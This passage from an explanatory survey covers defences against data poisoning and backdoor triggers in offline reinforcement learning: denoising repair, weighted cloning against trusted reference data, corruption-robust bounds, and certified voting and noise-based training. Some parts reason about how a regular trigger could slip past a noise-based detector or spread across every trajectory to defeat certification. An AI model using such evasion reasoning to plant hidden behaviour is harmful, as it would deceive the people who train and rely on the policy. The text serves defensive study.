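| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repair raised all 20 averages but did not undo all the damage. On the full hopper dataset with random state corruption, for example, IQL's score rose from 47.6 to 72.2, while its usual score on clean data is around 95. ADG added a modest amount of computing time, taking 0.78 hours on one graphics processor for the Walker2D data, compared with 3.9 hours to train IQL.

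These scores measure ordinary performance, which a backdoor hardly affects, so a repair method could fully restore a normal score and still leave the backdoor intact.

### Why perfect deletion was not enough

Liu and colleagues also tested a filter that deletes exactly the corrupted steps, which no real defender could have. Performance still did not fully recover to its clean level, especially with the smaller datasets. Decision Transformer and RDT performed worst with the incomplete trajectories. Training on the repaired data worked about as well as perfect deletion for CQL, IQL and RIQL, and much better for the two sequence models.

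Deleting a state removes more than one transition, because the state is also the next state of the transition before it. If 30% of states are corrupted at random, only 0.7², or 49%, of transitions have two clean states. Deleting every corrupted state and no clean ones would reduce the smaller half-cheetah dataset from about 20,000 transitions to 9,800.

The loss is far greater for a model that needs unbroken stretches of steps. With 30% corruption, runs of clean steps average 3.3 steps. A 20-step stretch has a 0.7^20, or 0.08%, chance of being entirely clean, so a 1,000-step episode would contain fewer than one such stretch on average. The defender could join the surviving steps, but the robot would then seem to jump from one posture to another. If the defender also recalculated the remaining return without the deleted rewards, the result would be wrong too.

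The gaps left by deletion matter less at the poisoning rates used in some backdoor attacks. If an attacker alters 5% of states at random, deleting exactly those states leaves 90% of transitions and 36% of 20-step stretches intact. Repair therefore has less of an advantage over deletion at such rates, at least for algorithms that learn from single transitions.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues used ADG's detector as an ordinary filter, deleting the flagged steps instead of repairing them. This did not consistently help IQL or RIQL, and lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 was no better. They then also deleted the corrupted steps that the detector had missed, but the dataset repaired by ADG still gave better results. The deletion was still imperfect because it included clean steps that the detector had flagged by mistake, which may be why it did worse.

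When the detector mistakenly flags a clean step, deletion only removes that step, while repair replaces real data with the denoiser's estimate.

### Comparing with a trusted reference set

ADG learns from the suspect dataset alone. A defender who has a trusted reference set can train a classifier to tell the two apart. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, do this with whole trajectories. They train a network on equal numbers of reference and suspect trajectories, so that its output d is close to 1 for trajectories that look like the reference set and close to 0 for those that do not. Each suspect trajectory then receives a weight

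w = min(2, max(0.001, d / (1 − d)))

and behaviour cloning multiplies the trajectory's loss by w. An output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, an output of 0.1 gives 0.11, and anything above two-thirds gives the maximum of 2. The policy itself does not train on the reference set.

The name comes from the fraction d / (1 − d), which for an ideal classifier equals p_clean(τ) / p(τ), or how common trajectory τ is in clean data relative to the suspect dataset. If a fraction α of the suspect dataset's trajectories is poisoned and none of those could occur in clean data, the ratio is 1 / (1 − α) for clean trajectories, or 1.11 at 10% poisoning. For poisoned trajectories it is 0, which the formula replaces with 0.001.

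Pandian and Baheri also prove an upper bound on the error of the weighted loss. The bound does not depend on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, α, as long as the maximum weight is at least 1 / (1 − α). Their maximum of 2 meets this condition for datasets that are up to half poisoned.

They tested the method on four simulated robots, poisoning 20% to 100% of the trajectories in four ways:

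- *Rewards:* every positive reward becomes negative.
- *States:* each reading gets noise with a standard deviation of 5% of its normal spread.
- *Transitions:* the next states in the later part of a trajectory change places at random.
- *Actions:* each action gets noise with a standard deviation of 80% of the typical action range.

Weighted cloning kept over 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of trajectories poisoned. Ordinary cloning kept about 1 − 0.8α, where α is the fraction of trajectories poisoned, or 52% when α is 0.6. Weighted cloning beat the best of three other methods in 93% of the settings, but did 3% to 7% worse in some tests with light state poisoning.

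Some of the results are hard to explain. When every half-cheetah trajectory had noisy actions, weighted cloning earned a return of more than 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. But there were no clean trajectories to favour, and if the weights were about equal, the two methods should have produced nearly the same policy. That return is also more than twice the 4,706 that Gong and colleagues got from their best clean half-cheetah policy, though the two papers may have used different versions of the medium data. Pandian and Baheri do not discuss either point, so their results at the highest poisoning rates are weak evidence for the method.

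Weighting whole trajectories also cannot separate poison scattered through all of them from the clean data. A classifier might recognise that every suspect trajectory differs from the reference set and give each a weight of 0.001, but this would only shrink the whole loss by the same factor, and the policy would learn from the poison much as before. The defender would at least have a warning, since even an ideal classifier could not separate two clean datasets from the same source. However, clean data from a different robot or sensor could cause the same warning.

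### When the trusted data comes only from experts

The reference set in these tests held 20% of the expert trajectories, while the suspect data was medium grade. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can do so by skill level, without detecting any poison.

The earlier example of a mixed-quality, 2,000-episode dataset shows the effect on honest contributors. The table shows the weights an ideal classifier would produce with two different reference sets.

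| Episodes | Number | Weight with only good reference episodes | Weight with 30% poor reference episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, clean | 1,380 | 1.45 | 1.01 |
| Poor, clean | 600 | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Poisoned | 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the reference set contains only good episodes, the method gives the 600 poor but clean episodes as little weight as the poison. It could also miss 20 bad steps that an attacker inserts into an otherwise excellent episode, because most of that episode looks expert. Including a realistic share of poor episodes in the reference set avoids the first problem but does not make the 20 bad steps easier to find.

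Losing poor episodes can help behaviour cloning, so a higher score after weighting may come from selecting skilled behaviour rather than from reducing the influence of poison. A defender could test for this by using the same reference set to weight similar unpoisoned data. If the score rises there too, part of the benefit is unrelated to poisoning. Losing poor episodes is more likely to harm CQL and IQL.

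A small reference set is likely to miss rare behaviour, even if it is representative. If a recovery manoeuvre occurs in one episode in 1,000, a set of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no example. The classifier might then treat the manoeuvre as a sign of poisoning.

Pandian and Kshetri (2026), in *dataRLsec*, acknowledge that suitable reference data may not exist in every field, that it must be reliable and representative, and that finely modelled attacks could cause difficulties. They add a hash check, which compares a short code computed from the reference file with a stored one. A mismatch shows that the file has changed since the defender stored the code, but the check cannot show that the file was clean at that point.

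### Why a trigger may be harder to catch than noise

Nobody seems to have tested ADG on a dataset with a backdoor, so we can only infer how well it would work. There is reason to expect it to do worse than it does on random noise. ADG's score measures the part of a record that looks like noise, which is unpredictable because it differs in every record. A trigger has the same values every time, so a generative model that sees enough examples can learn it as a normal pattern.

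A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose three readings are independent in clean data, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a trigger sets all three to 3. At the noise level where ᾱ is 0.5, a perfect noise predictor trained only on clean data would give a typical clean record a score of 0.75 and a triggered record 6.75. If 10% of the training records had the trigger, the predictor would learn the combination, and the triggered record's score would fall to about 0.0001. At 1% poisoning, it would be about 0.01, still far below the score of a typical clean record.

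The neighbouring steps might not help either. If an attacker poisons 20 steps in a row, ten of the 11-step windows centred on them contain only poisoned steps, which are consistent with one another. Random corruption of 30% of steps, by contrast, leaves an average of seven clean neighbours out of ten. The theory behind ADG does not cover consecutive poisoning because it assumes independent Gaussian noise.

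One of ADG's tests suggests that its detector can sometimes catch damage that follows a repeated pattern. Liu and colleagues set 30% of the recorded actions to zero. Repair raised the half-cheetah score from 3.8 to 31.3, close to the 38.9 achieved with clean data, and the hopper score from 14.0 to 45.5, compared with 81.8 with clean data. They do not report how many of the zeros the detector flagged. The zeros were scattered at random, so most had intact neighbours. ADG might work similarly well on scattered triggers, particularly if training at high noise levels keeps the detector from learning them.

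Image diffusion models can learn triggers from poisoned data. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on data in which 10% of the pictures had a trigger and a false label. When they prompted one generator with that label, 73% of its pictures contained the trigger, compared with about half of the training pictures with that label, assuming the ten classes were equally large.

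The same study found a possible use for this. At 1% poisoning, most of the generated pictures with a trigger showed the right object for their label. In one test, the backdoor worked 0.7% of the time on a classifier trained on generated pictures, compared with 87% on one trained on the original data. At 5% poisoning, those rates rose to 56% and 99%. On another dataset with a different trigger, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time at 1% poisoning. A robot version would have to regenerate the entire dataset. ADG copies unflagged steps unchanged, so any poison that the detector missed would remain.

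A trigger's regularity might make ADG do worse, but it might help a classifier with trusted data. If the trigger appears in many suspect trajectories and never in the reference set, it is a useful clue. *De-Pois* (2021) provides some support from outside reinforcement learning. It generates additional training data from a small trusted sample, trains a model on the result and flags records on which that model's output looks wrong. Its average F1 score was above 0.9 against four types of poisoning attack. A natural trigger would be harder to detect because it could also appear in the reference set, followed by good actions. The classifier would then have to learn the connection between the trigger and what the robot did next.

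### What happens to a repaired backdoor record

If ADG did flag a BAFFLE record, the outcome would depend on which parts it repaired. When it repairs only states, the denoiser could erase the trigger but leave the bad action and high reward in place. The policy would then learn to take the bad action in an ordinary state. This could turn a hidden backdoor into a general loss of performance, which ordinary testing would at least reveal.

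Repairing states, actions and rewards together avoids that problem if the denoiser gets all three right. Repair could also help if the denoiser left the trigger and corrected only the action and reward. The record would then pair the trigger with good behaviour, much like the batch of good actions that suppresses the backdoor in *UBA-ORL*. These outcomes are also inferences. To find out which one occurs, a defender would need to train a policy on the repaired data and test it with the trigger present.

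Repair works against at least some image poisoning. *DataElixir* (2023) uses diffusion models to purify image datasets that contain backdoor triggers, and *ECLIPSE* (2024) trains its diffusion model on an enlarged version of a very small set of clean images. A denoiser trained only on trusted data cannot learn the attacker's trigger as normal. For a robot, however, the trusted set would have to include falls, stumbles and recoveries, or the denoiser might change those into ordinary running.

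## Protection that does not depend on spotting the poison

Filters and repair methods have to tell poisoned records from clean ones, but some defences do not. These either leave any poison in the dataset and limit how much a few records can change the trained policy, or control where the records come from.

### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how well any algorithm can do after an attacker has replaced a fraction ε of the transitions. They studied linear decision problems, in which d known features describe each state and action, and the expected rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of those features. The attacker can inspect the clean data first and write anything into the replaced transitions. Under these assumptions, the learned policy can fall short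 of the best one by an amount of order

dHε

where H is the number of steps in an episode. No algorithm can beat this on every such problem with a probability above one in four.

The proof uses a simple table of states and actions, in which each state-action pair is one feature. Suppose there are 20 pairs and 100,000 transitions, and ε is 1%. At least one pair appears in no more than 5,000 transitions. The attacker spends all 1,000 alterations on that pair, changing rewards of 0 to 1, which raises its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7. If another action in the same state averages 0.6, the altered action now looks better. Clean data could look the same if that action really did average 0.7. Whichever action the learner picks, it loses 0.1 per step in one of the two cases.

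Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker still controls 1% of it. The attack can succeed by altering only rewards, and the attacker only needs to know how often each pair tends to appear. If the number of features d is at least 1/ε, which is 100 at 1% poisoning, the attacker can alter every record of the rarest pair, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible. This is a worst case, and individual problems differ. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines which linear problems are vulnerable to reward poisoning and which are intrinsically robust.

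These results concern the return in normal running, so they do not rule out a backdoor.

### Why the data cannot reveal ε

A filter's removal budget depends on a guess at ε, and Zhang and colleagues proved that an offline learner generally needs such a guess. If an algorithm approaches the best policy on every clean dataset as the amount of data grows, some poisoned dataset will make it fail badly. The proof assumes that the data covers some actions poorly.

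Their example has only two actions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of action A, all with a reward of 1, and 99,000 records of action B, with an average reward of 0.5. Action A may really be that good, or it may always earn 0 and an attacker with ε = 1% may have changed all 1,000 rewards. Both cases produce the same dataset, so no test on the dataset can tell them apart. If a filter has a budget of zero, it keeps A's records, and the policy loses 0.5 per step if they are poisoned. If a filter with a budget of 1,000 deletes them, the policy loses the same amount if they are genuine. The defender needs information from outside the dataset, such as a trusted reference set or permission to try A a few times.

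For data with poor coverage, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes ε as an input. It lowers its value estimates for rarely recorded actions, and lowers them further when ε is larger. In the example, it would avoid A. That choice is safe, but it is wasteful if A is genuine.

With good coverage, the learner no longer needs a value for ε. If A had 50,000 records, the same 1,000 alterations could shift its average reward by only 0.02. The guess at ε therefore matters most for rare behaviour, which outlier filters also tend to delete.

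### Later theory

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to nonlinear value estimates, including those of neural networks. Its algorithm gives less weight to records that have few similar records in the dataset. An attacker therefore gains less by concentrating on a rare case, but genuine rare records also lose influence. The algorithm needs the total amount of corruption as an input. For linear problems, the extra loss grows with d and the corruption at the same rate as Zhang and colleagues' lower limit.

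A dataset may also have more features than trajectories, in which case the earlier guarantees become too weak to be useful. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, studied problems in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, although the learner does not know which. With enough data, their method limits the loss to the order of

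H³√(κsε)

where κ is large if the data covers the best policy poorly. The comparable limit for Zhang and colleagues' method has d in place of s. If only 10 of 10,000 features matter, the new limit is smaller by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. This does not contradict the unavoidable loss, because the hard problems in that proof use all their features.

The method's settings still depend on ε, and its most accurate version is too slow for large problems. A faster way of fitting the data replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, which raises the value from 0.10 to 0.32 at 1% poisoning. Even with this faster fit, Tran, Nika and colleagues know of no efficient way to carry out one of the remaining steps.

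### Letting separate policies vote

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such defence against general poisoning in offline reinforcement learning. The defender uses a number computed from the contents of each trajectory to assign it to one of, say, 50 groups, then trains a separate policy on each group. In every state the 50 policies vote, and the agent takes the most popular action. Since each trajectory belongs to only one group, inserting a poisoned one can change only one policy's vote.

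If the winning action has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the vote can withstand

K = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

changes to the dataset. (If the runner-up would win a tie, n₂ goes up by one.) Suppose 34 policies vote to brake, 12 to accelerate and 4 to hold speed. Then K is 11. An attacker who turned 11 votes from braking to accelerating would produce a 23–23 tie, which braking wins if it comes first in the fixed order for ties. A twelfth would make it 22–24.

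Wu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one deletion plus one addition, because the altered version may fall into a different group. The 11 changes therefore cover 11 inserted trajectories but only five altered ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a dataset that is already poisoned. If braking leads by 22 votes and the attacker controls at most 11 votes, policies trained on clean data would also have chosen braking. This holds even when a trigger is in view, so a defender can check the margin while the agent runs without knowing the trigger.

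With 50 groups, even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 25 changes, however large the dataset is. Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and a simulated motorway. The most changes it tolerated were about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories for Freeway, a road-crossing game, and 0.01% of the 209,049 for Breakout. With DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, it tolerated on average about 17 changes in Freeway, 7 on the motorway and 2 in Breakout. The best action in Freeway is nearly always to move forward, so the policies mostly agree. In Breakout the paddle changes direction often, and the policies may disagree as the ball arrives.

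Counting votes from several recent steps can widen a narrow margin. In one of the paper's examples, six policies split 3–3 in the current state, which leaves no tolerance at all. Over the last seven states the count is 36–6, and the attacker would have to control three policies to overturn it. But old votes are a poor guide when the right action changes quickly, as the average returns with DQN show:

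| Task | One policy trained on all the data | 50 policies, votes from the current state | 50 policies, votes from the last four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Motorway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

The 97.6 figure is rough because Breakout returns for the single policy varied greatly from run to run. Voting is also slow. In a version that chooses how many recent steps to count, a Freeway episode took 79 seconds with 50 policies, compared with 2.5 seconds for one policy.

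COPA needs a short list of possible actions. The half-cheetah's actions are continuous, so 50 policies would almost never vote for exactly the same one. Splitting its 1,000 episodes into 50 groups would also leave each policy only 20 to train on.

### Training with noise

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, MuCD, that also works for continuous actions. It uses *differential privacy*, a technique originally meant to stop a trained model from revealing individual records. During training, the defender caps how far any one record or trajectory can move the network, then adds random noise to each update. If datasets D and D′ differ by at most r records, then for any set S of possible policies,

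P(training on D gives a policy in S) ≤ e^β × P(training on D′ gives a policy in S) + δ

where β grows with r, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. Poisoning r records therefore cannot make a bad policy much more likely than it was before. For returns between 0 and B, it follows that

J̃ ≥ e^(−β) (J − Bδ)

where J is the average return after training on clean data and J̃ is the average return after training on poisoned data. The published results use a variant of this formula that gives stronger guarantees.

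On the half-cheetah, ordinary IQL training earned an average return of 96.5 on the paper's scale. Adding noise at three increasing levels reduced this to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4. At the middle level, the guaranteed return was 48.8 if an attacker changed 200 of the 2,000 trajectories, and 23.2 if they changed 400. Two actual attacks, neither of which used a trigger, did much less damage. Replacing the rewards in 10% of trajectories with random numbers left a return of 79.7, and reversing the signs of those rewards instead left 68.5.

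The inequality should also limit the damage from a backdoor, because it holds for any measure of the policy's performance, including its return when the trigger is present. J is then the return a cleanly trained policy would earn with the trigger present. A defender cannot measure this return, but it may be close to the normal return, since BAFFLE's trigger did little harm to clean policies. A defender whose dataset may already be poisoned also has no clean policy to measure. Applying the inequality in both directions removes the need for one, but gives a weaker guarantee.

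For games with a short list of actions, MuCD can also certify individual decisions, as COPA does. These results are for DQN:

| Game | Training | Return on clean data | Average number of changed trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | MuCD, noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | MuCD, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
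| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

MuCD is clearly better than COPA in Freeway, but in Breakout its advantage is small when the two have similar returns. The drop in return also depends on the algorithm. At noise level 2 in Breakout, the return of C51, a relative of DQN, fell from 389.3 to 102.7.

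The paper reports that in Freeway, MuCD guarantees that the return will fall by less than half with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. MuCD's dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. The COPA percentage presumably refers to Wu and colleagues' dataset of 121,892, since 0.008% of 976 is less than one trajectory. That would be about 10 trajectories, so MuCD would tolerate about seven times as many, although the percentages differ by a factor of about 900.

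### Poison in every trajectory

A guarantee that holds only up to a certain number of poisoned trajectories does not protect against an attacker who alters a little of every trajectory. The half-cheetah dataset used to test MuCD has 2,000 trajectories and two million transitions. An attacker who changes one transition per trajectory alters 0.1% of the transitions but poisons every trajectory. Every group in COPA would then contain poison, so the attacker could in principle control every vote. Poisoning 1% of transitions at random has nearly the same effect, since almost no 1,000-step episode would stay clean.

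MuCD can count altered transitions instead of altered trajectories, and for the same guaranteed return it tolerates roughly ten times as many. In Freeway, it tolerates about 700 altered transitions out of two million, or 0.035%, whereas BAFFLE's 10% poisoning rate would mean 200,000.

COPA can also run out of clean groups when the attacker poisons whole trajectories. Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of the half-cheetah's 1,000 episodes, and the defender divides them all at random among 50 groups. Each group has about a 13% chance of receiving no poisoned episodes, so only six or seven groups would be clean on average.

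### Knowing where the data came from

A dataset's publisher can post its *hash*, a short code like the one Pandian and Kshetri use to check a reference file. If the hash is secure, an attacker cannot realistically make a different file with the same hash, so anyone who downloads a copy can check that it hasn't been altered since the hash was computed. This would stop an attacker who edits a dataset and offers it on another site, unless they can also edit the posted hash. It would not stop a dishonest maintainer, or a contributor who poisoned the data before the publisher computed the hash.

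A defender who records who contributed each trajectory can delete everything from one source. This could help against the two-batch attack in *UBA-ORL*, where deleting only the batch with good actions activates the backdoor. If both batches came from the same account, deleting by source would remove them together. An attacker could avoid this by submitting each batch from a different account.

Source records can also make a weak filter much more informative. The earlier filter, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, had a precision of only 15% at 1% poisoning. Suppose 100 contributors supplied 10,000 transitions each, and one of them supplied all the poison. The filter would flag about 9,000 of that contributor's transitions and about 500 from each of the others. The attacker would be obvious, though in practice an honest beginner with unusual data might also have a high count. The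 attacker could shrink this difference by spreading the poison over many accounts.

A defender could also assign contributors, rather than individual trajectories, to COPA's groups. A malicious contributor would then affect only one vote, even if they poisoned every trajectory they uploaded. The guarantee would depend on how many accounts an attacker can open, and some groups might contain mostly unskilled data. Wu and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

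*ORL-Auditor* (2024) presents a way to check whether a given policy was trained on a particular dataset. This is mainly useful to a dataset's owner who suspects unauthorised use. If researchers later found poison in a public dataset, an audit could also help identify the policies trained on it. It would not show which records were poisoned or whether a dataset was safe.

### How these defences compare with filtering

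| Defence | What it assumes | What it promises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Poisoned records that look different, and a reasonable removal budget | Less poison, with no guarantee | Lost clean data, especially rare behaviour |
| Corruption-robust algorithms | A problem that fits the theory, and often a known ε | A limit on the loss in normal running | Excessive caution about rare actions |
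| COPA | Few poisoned trajectories and a short list of actions | The same action as with clean data, where the margin is wide enough | Many policies, each trained on little data |
| MuCD | Few poisoned trajectories or transitions | A limit on changes to actions or return | Lower return on clean data |
| Published hash | An honest original and a hash the attacker cannot edit | An unaltered copy | Very little |
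| Source records | Reliable identities and a reason to suspect someone | Removal of everything from that source | Record-keeping, and some honest data lost |

A defender can combine filtering with COPA and keep its guarantee by filtering each group separately, after the split. However, each filter then has only a fiftieth of the data, which makes it harder to tell poison from ordinary rare behaviour. Filtering the whole dataset first can break the guarantee, which assumes that one trajectory affects only its own group. A range check, for example, depends on the overall mean and standard deviation, so a single extreme trajectory could shift both and change which records the filter deletes in all 50 groups.
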